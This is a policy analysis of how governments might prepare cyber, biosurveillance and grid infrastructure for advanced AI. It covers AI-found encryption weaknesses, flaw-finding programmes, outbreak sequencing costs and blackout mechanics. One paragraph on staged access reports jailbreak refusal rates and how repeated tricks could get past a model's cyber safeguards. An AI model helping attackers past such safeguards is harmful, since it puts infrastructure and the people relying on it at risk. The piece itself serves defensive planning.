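Encryption is a special case because engineers have to replace it before anyone breaks it. RSA, a method from the 1970s, protects a large share of internet traffic and lets a device check that a software update really comes from its maker. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product, called factoring, takes an enormous amount of computing. Longer products, measured in bits, are harder to factor.

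From 2020 until this autumn, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of an AI coding agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude and published its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (2026). Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, explains that 2,048-bit keys, the usual minimum today, remain out of reach of ordinary computers. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times as hard as the latest record, and attributes the new records to faster engineering, not new mathematics.

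The immediate danger is to 1,024-bit RSA keys, which standards bodies have already told people to stop using but which old equipment may still contain. In September, researchers found a practical way to forge signatures made with keys of that length without factoring them (TechSpot, *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*, 2026). In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made both forging and factoring easier (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). A forged signature could let an attacker install malicious software on a pump controller that accepts any update with a valid signature.

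In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published the details, and they say the public faces no immediate threat. But they now plan to replace their own encryption with post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Post-quantum methods rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers.

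Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told the owners of national security systems to speed up the same change. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, presumably to read them once they can, and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The warning about equipment matters more for infrastructure, because a controller that a utility installs in 2027 could still be running in 2047, twelve years after NIST plans to disallow RSA altogether.

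The new methods could also have weaknesses. In November Anthropic found a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation to break the current standards than older attacks, which are already impractical. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that one method can be quickly swapped for another.

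Based on their advice on swapping, a government could require that all new control equipment allow its encryption to be changed without replacing hardware. This adds little cost when a utility is buying the equipment anyway. Replacing working equipment early costs far more. The White House estimated in 2024 that changing encryption would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. The purchasing rule is a low-regret measure, while early replacement is a hedge, because much of its benefit depends on quantum computers or AI-discovered attacks that may not arrive.

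### Programmes that use AI to find and fix flaws

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gives selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, and Anthropic also scans open-source software. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, from Value The Markets, reports that more than 40 organisations had joined by late May and that Anthropic is contributing up to $100 million in free use of the model and about $4 million for open-source security.

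Mythos has found far more suspected flaws than people have fixed. *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Anthropic's May count of 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Anthropic said then that the bottleneck was the human work of checking, reporting and repairing them. After five months it claimed that maintainers had fixed 421, which is under 2 per cent of the May total, though that total includes unconfirmed findings. The 421 is also uncertain, because VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that Anthropic's public lists did not add up to it. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought something was "fishy" about the May data and objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust figures it would not document. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

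Glasswing's budget seems poorly matched to the problem. The free use of the model is worth up to 25 times the money set aside for open-source security, but the scarce resource is software maintainers' time. A public programme could usefully pay for that time.

OpenAI also has a defensive programme, called Daybreak. In Patch the Planet, an OpenAI effort, the security firm Trail of Bits assigned engineers to work full-time with OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. OpenAI reports that hundreds of security issues were found and dozens of patches accepted, so repairs lag behind discoveries here too. The engineers also left the maintainers reusable tests and tools, which may prove more valuable than the first patches.

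DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that AI systems can write patches as well as find flaws in a two-year AI Cyber Challenge that ended in August 2025. Of the flaws the organisers planted, the finalists' systems found 77 per cent and correctly patched 61 per cent, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Many of the tools are free and should help water systems and rural hospitals, which lack the staff to search their own software, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. However, the tools do little for a hospital that cannot change the code in its scanners.

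Miles Brundage's August 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, *Operation Patchlight*, proposes a much larger effort that would coordinate AI companies, security firms, industry and charities to secure open-source code and critical infrastructure. He puts the cost at $2.4 billion in direct funding over three years, from public and private sources, and says organisers could make the operation larger or smaller. He argues that the return would be very positive if it reduced the problem even slightly.

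Another approach is to write software in languages that prevent whole classes of flaws. Programmers wrote much of the world's basic software in C and C++, where a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Microsoft said in 2019 that such mistakes accounted for about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year. Memory-safe languages such as Rust reject most of these mistakes before the program runs. Google found that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages and left the old code alone.

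AI could also translate the old code. The Great Refactor, another 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress, would spend about $100 million to secure 100 million lines of open-source code by 2030, or roughly a dollar a line. At a 2025 conference, DARPA's acting director said that AI combined with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program does what its designers specified, could all but eliminate software vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025). That now seems less far-fetched for individual libraries. But a translated library is a bigger change than a patch, so the maker of a pump controller has more to test before using it, which makes the installation problem worse at first.

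Recovery drills need no new technology. Staff practise restoring systems from backups that an intruder cannot reach, and practise running the service by hand while the computers are down. The main cost is staff time, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes free exercise materials. Drills also help staff recover from attacks that nobody foresaw.

### What incidents without advanced AI have cost

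In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine around the world within hours. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion. Microsoft had issued a patch for the main flaw three months earlier. But NotPetya also stole passwords and used them to enter patched machines, so faster patching would have reduced the damage but not prevented it. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and lost up to $300 million.

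In the most expensive health-care case, criminals broke into Change Healthcare in February 2024 through a remote-access page that required only a password. The company processes payments for much of the US medical system, and the attack left pharmacies and hospitals across the country unable to process claims. It cost the parent company, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion that year.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and interrupted work at hospitals, banks and airlines. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. A programme that speeds up updates can therefore cause the kind of damage it is meant to prevent, unless it sends them to a few machines first. American Airlines was running almost normally within a day or so after the outage, while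 Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. Microsoft attributed Delta's slow recovery to its old systems, but Delta held CrowdStrike responsible.

These figures can be used to test whether Patchlight would repay its $2.4 billion without counting any benefit from AI. NotPetya and the Change Healthcare attack together cost about $13 billion in the ten years from 2017. If attacks continued at that rate and Patchlight's improvements lasted ten years, it would have to prevent about 18 per cent of the damage, which is a substantial share. But this calculation leaves out every other attack of the decade, so the true threshold is much lower. It also overstates the gain to the United States, since part of NotPetya's damage occurred in other countries.

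More importantly, neither attack relied on a flaw that Patchlight's AI would have been the first to find. Maintainers had already fixed the main flaw that NotPetya exploited, and Change Healthcare needed multi-factor authentication. Patchlight passes the no-regrets test if it pays for installing fixes and improving basic protection, but may well fail if it mostly produces more patches.

Smaller proposals are easier to judge. Suppose, using invented figures, that updating the software, login checks and backups at one rural hospital costs $200,000, and an attack that closes the hospital for weeks costs $5 million. The work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such an attack by at least 4 percentage points over the years that the protection lasts. Doing the same at 200 hospitals would cost $40 million, less than 2 per cent of Patchlight's budget.

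### Whether defenders can use their lead

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that defenders had about four months to prepare. That period ends in December, when readers can roughly check the estimate.

For the first three months the signs were fairly good. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system behind most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later the NCSC described the marked rise since September. Kimi's weights were released between the two statements, and AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December.

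The estimate looks about right for well-run organisations and too generous for the rest. Organisations with old, unrepaired weaknesses had about a month before AI-assisted attacks began to increase. Well-defended networks have a little lead time left because the models that beat Zero Energy are still behind their companies' safeguards, but it probably won't last long. The NCSC judged in its annual review that AI-powered malware would probably hit British infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

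The rise in attacks supports an old objection to AI-assisted defence, that the same tools help attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks they help attackers more for now. He started from security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that offence is a technical problem and defence a political one (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let an AI system act on its own and try again if it fails. But if a hospital does this on its own network, the system may switch off something a patient needs, so managers have to approve each change and somebody has to answer for mistakes. Chismon does not think autonomous defensive systems are mature enough to rely on.

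One reply is that AI companies can give defenders the tools first, as Glasswing does. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare this to a quarantine, which gains time without curing anyone. They argue that defenders will waste the lead unless someone also organises triage and distributes fixes to those who need them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly argues that AI will not strengthen defence automatically.

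Staged access also lets some misuse through. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with disallowed cyber work, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten different tricks would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real chance should be lower, because attempts are probably not independent and OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts the riskier ones. Open-weight models lack this safeguard because people can run them without an account.

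Once every copy of a program is patched, that flaw is gone for good and attackers have to find another. AI should therefore favour defenders where patches install themselves, as on phones and web browsers, and attackers where installation takes months, as it does for most infrastructure today. For such infrastructure, the extra benefit A in the formula S + pA − C could be negative for a programme that only finds flaws, because attackers can learn from each published patch about a hole that will stay open in old equipment. The same programme would help if it also paid for installing patches or disconnecting old equipment from the internet.

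### The verdict for the early, middle and late worlds

The individual measures fare differently, and much of the difference is lead time.

| Measure | Early world | Middle world | Late world | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, login checks and monitoring for small operators | Working within a year or two | Works, with upkeep | Works, with upkeep | No-regrets |
| Recovery drills and protected backups | Working within months | Works | Works | No-regrets |
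| AI flaw-finding with money for installation | Helps internet services, reaches some equipment | Works | Works | Probably no-regrets |
| AI flaw-finding alone | May help attackers of old equipment | Mixed | Mixed | Not no-regrets |
| Translating code into memory-safe languages | Too late for most equipment | Works | Works | Probably no-regrets |
| Replaceable encryption in new equipment | Protects few sites | Protects some | Protects most | Low-regret |
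| Early replacement of old equipment | Mostly too late | Partly complete | Costly if attacks stay rare | Hedge |

In the early world, a programme that takes two years to reach small hospitals and water companies may not repay its cost from ordinary incidents before transformative AI arrives, just as the radio network may not. But attacks will probably rise fastest in that world, so the AI-related benefit is largest there. Defences hold up best when they don't depend on the attacker being less skilled than the defender. Offline backups and the ability to operate pumps by hand still work against a model that costs $168 a run. Patching one known flaw is worth less when the attacker can cheaply find another.

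The middle scenario, in which transformative AI arrives in about ten years, suits cyber defence best. Ten years is long enough for safer code to pass through manufacturers' testing and for utilities to replace part of their equipment, provided that purchasing rules change now. If governments wait until 2030 to change them, much of the equipment that utilities buy under the old rules will still be in use when transformative AI arrives.

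If transformative AI arrives late, the case for these investments rests on ordinary incidents. Basic protection and drills would have repaid their cost over the past decade without any advanced AI, and equipment with replaceable encryption would be in most substations by the 2040s. The risk is neglect, because software needs patching for as long as anyone uses it. A one-off grant that buys two years of updates would leave a hospital exposed again a few years later. The budget therefore has to include upkeep, and the $200,000 in the invented example would have to be spent again in some form every few years. The hospital's threshold of 4 percentage points would then apply to each round of spending, which is still modest if attacks remain as common as they are now.

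## Biosurveillance

Cyberattacks on hospitals are frequent enough that analysts can add up what better defence would have saved. Pandemics come only a few times a century, but a bad one costs trillions of dollars, so the value of preparing for them has to be averaged over rare events. Writers on AI policy usually recommend sequencing the genetic material in sewage and travellers' nasal swabs, so that officials can notice a new pathogen before it fills the hospitals. This would cost the United States about $80 million a year. Natural pandemics alone seem to justify that cost many times over, provided that someone acts on the warning.

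### How officials learn of an outbreak

Most outbreaks are first noticed in a clinic. An infected person feels ill after a few days and may see a doctor, who may order a test. The usual laboratory test, PCR (polymerase chain reaction), uses probes that bind to the genome of one chosen pathogen. It is cheap and sensitive, but it detects only that pathogen. When a disease is new, the tests come back negative, and health officials may hear of it only after a doctor notices several patients with the same unexplained illness. Many countries also count symptoms in emergency departments (syndromic surveillance), which can reveal an unusual wave of illness but not its cause.

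Clinics are best at detecting diseases that make people ill quickly. HIV takes years to cause AIDS, and it had been spreading for decades when American doctors first described the disease in 1981.

Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak earlier because infected people shed many viruses whether or not they feel ill, and one sample from a treatment plant covers a whole town. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London sewage before any patient had been paralysed, and offered a booster vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine. Sewage also helps track variants of a known virus. According to *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*, American sewage samples provided some of the first detections of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in 2021.

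Airports are another good place to look for new infections, since travellers carry them between continents within days. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects nasal swabs from volunteers arriving on international flights, as well as wastewater from aircraft. More than a million travellers had taken part by January 2026. In June 2025 the programme detected the world's first known case of a new branch of H3N2 influenza, clade K, according to CDC's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*.

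PCR on sewage or swabs finds only known pathogens, but metagenomic sequencing can also detect new ones. A laboratory breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments, sequences them, and compares the results, called reads, with databases of known organisms. Reads that match nothing, or match only in part, may come from a new pathogen. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed a worldwide network that would use this method. The research group that took the name Nucleic Acid Observatory, now part of the non-profit SecureBio, has since produced much of the evidence on what such a network would cost.

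### What decides whether a virus shows up

Let x be the share of people who caught a virus this week, n the number of reads, and b the virus's share of the genetic material for each unit of x. The expected number of reads from the virus is

k = n × b × x.

A laboratory can increase n by paying for more sequencing, but it has little control over x, and b varies enormously. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated b in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* by combining sewage data from four earlier studies with figures on how many people were infected at the time. In northern California, b was about 0.000024 for the COVID-19 virus. If 1 per cent of people caught the virus in a week, a billion reads would include about 240 from it, and if 0.01 per cent did, two or three. In Ohio the virus was so scarce in the samples that a billion reads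 would probably include none even if 1 per cent of people caught it in a week.

The researchers had already adjusted for local infection rates, so the gap must come from something else. Stormwater may dilute the sewage, bacteria in the pipes add their own genetic material, and each laboratory prepares samples differently. Gut viruses such as norovirus are much easier to find than viruses that infect the lungs.

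Grimm and colleagues then calculated the yearly cost of sequencing at a single site, counting a virus as detected once 100 of its reads had appeared. For a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, the cost depends on how early officials want to know:

| Sewage data from | Detection by the time 1% have been infected | Detection by 0.01% | Detection by 0.01%, with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 |
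| Southern California | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $287,000 |
| Ohio | $11.8 million | more than $1 billion | no data |

Enrichment means capturing the genetic material of chosen viruses with probes before sequencing. It cut the cost of early detection by a factor of 24 to 29. In a British study, *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* (2023), enrichment did well at tracking known viruses in detail, while untargeted sequencing was too insensitive. But enriching for chosen viruses may make the system worse at finding others, which is the purpose of metagenomics. Targeting a long list of viruses is a reasonable compromise. Biobot Analytics used probes for more than 3,000 viruses this summer, and a new virus that closely resembles one of them might well be detected.

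These estimates rest on little data. Untargeted sequencing found no influenza, a leading candidate for the next pandemic, in the sewage samples. Anyone planning a network should test the sewage at each proposed site before setting the budget, because a poor site could cost hundreds of times as much as a good one.

Aircraft waste may be a better source than city sewage. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) reports that human viruses' share of the genetic material was about 13 times as large in pooled waste from Boston's airport as in the city's sewage. If one person in 1,000 had the COVID-19 virus, detecting it by sequencing would cost about $1,000 with city sewage and $75 with aircraft waste. The comparison covers four days at one airport. Far fewer people contribute to an aircraft sample than to a treatment plant's,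 so the sample could miss a rare infection.

### What two weeks of warning is worth

If infections double every 3 days, a response that starts 14 days sooner starts with about 25 times fewer infections (2^(14/3)), such as 400 instead of 10,000. Each extra day that a sample waits in a laboratory raises the number of infections by 26 per cent, so the speed of sequencing matters as well as its price. If infections doubled every 6 days, starting 14 days sooner would mean only 5 times fewer infections.

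A 14-day lead is near the top of the range that the evidence supports. The figure comes from *Wastewater sequencing reveals early cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission*, a 295-day study of a university campus and the surrounding county that detected variants of concern up to 14 days earlier in sewage than in patients. Economists usually assume less. Sahakyan, Champredon and colleagues (2026), in *Economic evaluation of wastewater surveillance in Ontario, Canada*, modelled gains of 1 to 10 days. A five-day gain would mean about a third as many infections when the response starts.

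This warning is useful only if someone responds to it. The figure of 25 compares two dates on the same epidemic curve, and without a response the epidemic will follow that curve whether or not a laboratory detects it. If the response makes infections shrink, the whole outbreak ends up roughly 25 times smaller than if the same response had begun on the later date.

Early warning helps even when the response is weak. Suppose masks and testing only lengthen the doubling time from 3 days to 10. A country that takes these steps two weeks earlier than another would reach any given number of infections about 33 days later. (It would be 14/3 − 14/10, or about 3.3, doublings behind, and each now takes 10 days.) It could use that month to produce tests or begin vaccine trials.

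In early 2020 the United States had nine weeks' warning of the new coronavirus and made poor use of it. Chinese scientists published the genome on 11 January, and the White House declared a national emergency on 13 March. In between, CDC sent out faulty test kits and few laboratories had any others. Given that response, two more weeks of notice would probably have changed little.

Some parts of a response have to work within days, before anyone has designed a vaccine. Fist and colleagues, whose list of low-regret policies includes the $80 million for early warning, also want reserves of medicines and respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air). They recommend paying factories to stay ready to produce vaccines and drugs, and promising in advance to buy antivirals that work against many viruses. For indoor air, they call for large trials of disinfecting vapours and far-UVC, an ultraviolet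 light that may kill airborne germs without harming people. Unlike most emergency measures, cleaner air needs no warning, and it would also reduce ordinary flu and colds every winter.

Responding to an outbreak costs far more than detecting it. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports US health agencies' estimates, from a 2026 plan, of what they would need for future emergencies. The agency that funds vaccine and drug development would need $13.7 billion in 2027, up from $1.8 billion in 2026, and the national stockpile would need $2.1 billion, up from $750 million. An early-warning system costs about half a per cent of those two estimates combined, so cost is a poor reason to reject one, but it would make little sense to buy one without also increasing funding for the response.

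Health departments can also receive results quickly without knowing how to act on them. During this summer's football World Cup, Biobot and researchers at Baylor College of Medicine sequenced 579 sewage samples from 14 sites that serve about 14 million people. Matus and Harrison report in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (2026) that partners heard of a worrying result in under 12 hours on average. Health departments then asked how sure they could be, what a positive result meant and what to tell the public. Matus and Harrison concluded that the technology works and that the response needs more investment. Biobot sells the technology, so it has a commercial interest in the first conclusion.

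In one alarm, the team found rubella, the virus that causes German measles, at a single site, where its level neither rose nor fell. The sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratories, and a nearby facility makes rubella products. Nobody was in danger, but without a validated PCR test for rubella in sewage, the team could not reach a firm conclusion. A network that looks for thousands of viruses every week will find many such oddities. Health departments therefore need technical staff who can interpret them, and they need to agree beforehand on what evidence is enough to act on.

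### What exists and who pays

The $80 million comes from a proposal written for the Institute for Progress. Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, divides it into three parts, all of which extend programmes that CDC already runs:

- $44 million a year to sequence nasal swabs from travellers at 20 US airports, with results in about a day
- $10 million to sequence pooled aircraft wastewater at six airports
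- $26 million to sequence samples from patients with respiratory illness who have tested negative for known pathogens

Grimm expects the swabs to detect a new respiratory pathogen before it has infected 0.015 per cent of air travellers (about one in 6,700), and aircraft wastewater to detect it before it has infected 0.04 per cent (one in 2,500). These figures come from his own simulations, and he works at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would like to see such a system built. The figures apply to travellers, but an outbreak that began inside the United States might appear first in the patient samples, and Grimm does not estimate how soon those would reveal it.

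CDC already does part of this through Biothreat Radar, a programme it began in 2025. In the 2027 budget, the President requests another $45 million for the programme to expand traveller sampling and metagenomic testing. The $79.8 million requested for travel and port health is easily mistaken for the proposed $80 million, but it also pays for the doctors and vets at ports who deal with sick travellers and imported animals.

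The larger sewage network has less secure funding. CDC's National Wastewater Surveillance System, which relies mostly on PCR, has run since September 2020. The government spent more than $500 million of COVID-19 relief money on it between 2021 and 2024, but Congress has never given it a regular budget. By May it was running on leftover relief funds, according to Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). Public health organisations had asked for at least $120 million for the coming year, and senators from both parties had introduced a bill, the PREDICT Act, to expand the programme. In a letter published by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, scientific societies have separately requested $175 million for CDC's genetic sequencing programme.

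Philanthropists pay for most of the untargeted sequencing of American sewage. By October 2025, a coalition of university laboratories and SecureBio was processing samples from twenty cities, at about a billion read pairs each, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. The coalition's software also flags sequences that look engineered. It once found a modified virus that came from vaccine research near one of the sites, which was harmless but a useful test of the software.

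England tested sewage for COVID-19 in areas holding about three-quarters of its population, but ended the programme in 2022. The UK government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy promised a national biosurveillance network, and the UK Health Security Agency has since begun to pool metagenomic data from hospital patients. This work is closest to the third part of Grimm's proposal and has the same weakness, which is that it can detect a pathogen only after someone is ill enough to go to hospital.

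### The benefit from natural pandemics

CIDRAP's *National Academies* reports that, as recently as 2024, the US National Academies noted in a review of wastewater surveillance that nobody had done a cost-benefit study, though they thought prevention was very likely cheaper than treatment.

*The value of environmental surveillance for pandemic response*, a paper by RAND researchers, models the first year of a new pandemic like COVID-19. It estimates that getting a warning five days earlier than from syndromic surveillance would cut deaths from 149 to 134 per 100,000 people. The estimated net benefit is $1,450 per person, with a range of $609 to $2,740.

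For about 340 million Americans, that comes to some 51,000 lives and $490 billion. Pandemics at least as deadly as COVID-19 struck in 1918 and 2020, which suggests a roughly 2 per cent chance of another each year. The average benefit is then about $9.9 billion a year, more than 120 times the cost of the proposed system.

That ratio is probably too high, because the model assumes that the warning arrives and that the public health response is effective. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. The proposed system might provide less than five days of warning, or the first warning might come from a hospital abroad. But the system would cover its cost if it delivered only 0.8 per cent of the modelled benefit, or about 2 per cent using the low end of the range.

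Biosurveillance also brings smaller returns every year. By CDC's own estimate, its PulseNet network, which compares the genomes of food-poisoning bacteria to trace outbreaks, prevents about 270,000 illnesses each year and returns $70 for every dollar spent. PulseNet looks for bacteria already known to cause illness, but it shows that routine sequencing can pay off. States including New Mexico and Colorado have used sewage tests to contain measles, which infected nearly 2,300 Americans in 2025.

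By the climate definition, the early-warning system is a no-regrets measure with respect to AI. It is still a hedge with respect to pandemics, because in a typical year none occurs and most of the money buys only reassurance. People can disagree about whether the annual chance of a severe pandemic is 1 or 3 per cent, but a century of records limits the disagreement, and the answer hardly changes the decision. There is no comparable evidence to limit disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive.

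### Whether AI makes biological attacks easier

The extra benefit A for biosurveillance depends on how much AI helps people who want to cause an outbreak. AI models have done well on knowledge tests for some time. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Several companies released new models that year with added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*.

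An AI model that answers biology questions well may not help a novice do laboratory work. To test this, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience in the summer of 2025 and gave them eight weeks to attempt molecular biology tasks that stand in for the skills an attacker would need. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those without.

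Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial was unlikely to detect a modest effect on completion. The intermediate results, by contrast, favoured the group with AI, which did better at 16 of 17 steps, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, although the difference was not statistically significant. Under the trial's statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further through the tasks was between 81 and 96 per cent. Studies that gave novices written biology problems, with no bench work, have more often found a large gain from AI.

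Nearly everyone failed, with or without AI, so a sceptic can fairly say that manual skill seems to be the real obstacle. Fist and colleagues accept that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, but point out that models have since improved on every biology benchmark, including those for the practical know-how that novices lack. They also argue that AI favours attackers in biology, because attackers mostly lack information and know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories and physical infrastructure, which take years to build.

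The trial is some evidence against the first half of that argument. If novices lacked know-how, and AI could supply it in 2025, the two groups should have differed more. But the models have changed a great deal since, so a result from mid-2025 gives little assurance about those of December 2026. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than further argument. A trial of people with some laboratory training would also help, since they too might misuse biology. As with hacking, open-weight models weaken the protection that companies' safeguards give.

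The risk of natural pandemics is enough to justify the cost of an early-warning system, so a government can buy one without first settling when transformative AI will arrive. The arrival date matters more for measures that defend only against deliberate misuse.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories often order custom-made DNA from companies. Companies that screen these orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before shipping. Screening complements surveillance by trying to prevent dangerous pathogens from being made.

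Many large DNA suppliers already screen voluntarily, but a customer whom one company refuses can try another. In the United States, a May 2025 executive order called for a revised federal screening framework, and in August 2026 Fist and colleagues were still urging the White House science office to issue it. They also want Congress to pass an amendment requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders while burdening legitimate research as little as possible. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* goes further, recommending that screening consider what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, which should work better as AI tools design new sequences. It also recommends requiring sellers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, to verify their customers.

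Screening DNA orders does not help against natural pandemics. It would have some value against attackers who don't use AI, but such attacks have been so rare that nobody can estimate that value with any confidence. Screening requires software and staff time, and it delays honest researchers. These burdens look small compared with the harm avoided by preventing a single attack, which makes screening a low-regret measure. Strict rules could change that, for instance if they held up vaccine research during an outbreak. Much of the benefit also depends on other governments adopting similar rules, because one country's rule doesn't cover foreign suppliers.

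### Early, middle and late worlds

Grimm thinks the early-warning system would take two to three years to build, so under the early scenario it would start working at about the time transformative AI arrived, or a little before. It might still recover its cost sooner than the radio network. If it delivered a tenth of the modelled benefit, one year of operation would be worth about $1 billion on average, against roughly $240 million spent by then. But a natural pandemic is unlikely in that one year, and a government that expects AI within three years should start with quicker measures. It can keep the existing sewage network running, sequence more of the samples that airports and hospitals already collect, buy respirators, and decide who may act on an alert. Screening rules could probably take effect within a year or two, since the software already exists.

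If transformative AI takes ten years, there is time for slower measures that make a warning more useful, such as cleaner air in public buildings and standby vaccine factories. Some sequencing should begin now rather than waiting until it gets cheaper, because software that looks for anomalies has to learn what is normal at each site from months of past data. Sequencing everything in a sample should also remain useful against AI-designed pathogens, because it does not depend on a list of known threats. Possible misuse of the data needs watching. Grimm wants the data published within a day so that companies and researchers can build detection tools, while Fist and colleagues want limits on access to the small part of pathogen data most open to misuse. The two aims are compatible if somebody checks the data before release and removes human genetic material, as Grimm proposes.

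Over the 20 years of the late scenario, a 2 per cent yearly risk adds up to a one-in-three chance of at least one pandemic as bad as COVID-19. The warning network is most clearly worth having in that scenario, but it is also most likely to have lapsed, because it looks wasteful in every year without an outbreak. A government that funds the laboratories one year at a time may close them shortly before it needs them. The Belfer Center proposes a trust fund with money committed for several years, grants that match state spending, and extra funds released automatically in an emergency.

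## Grid resilience

Hospitals, water pumps and sequencing laboratories all need electricity, so a fragile grid weakens most other kinds of preparation. Proposals for "grid resilience" often combine three aims: fewer failures, faster recovery and more supply. More supply alone does not prevent blackouts. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, Spain was exporting about 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The case for new power stations also depends much more on when AI arrives. Measures that make failures rarer or recovery faster are better no-regrets investments, and several need little more than new settings, testing and practice. Large transformers are the main exception to this, because a new one takes years to arrive.

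### How a grid fails

Generators on a grid run in step, and the current alternates 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America. This frequency holds steady only while generators supply as much power as customers use. If a large power station stops, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. Their spinning mass, or inertia, slows the fall for a few seconds while automatic controls raise output elsewhere. If that is not enough, automatic switches disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, a step called load shedding.

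Generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage when frequency or voltage leaves a safe range. Each disconnection pushes the grid further from normal, so more generators disconnect. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, cut off millions of customers to prevent such a cascade. It later said the grid had been less than five minutes from total collapse.

Operators also have to control voltage locally. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that heavily loaded power lines lower voltage and lightly loaded ones raise it. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can correct a rise by absorbing reactive power, but only nearby, because reactive power does not travel well over long distances.

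The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessively high voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the report of the 49 experts who investigated it. In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the network. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but both steps reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts (MW) of generation. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and triggered the next. The grid lost more than 2.5 GW in 78 seconds, and the last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24.

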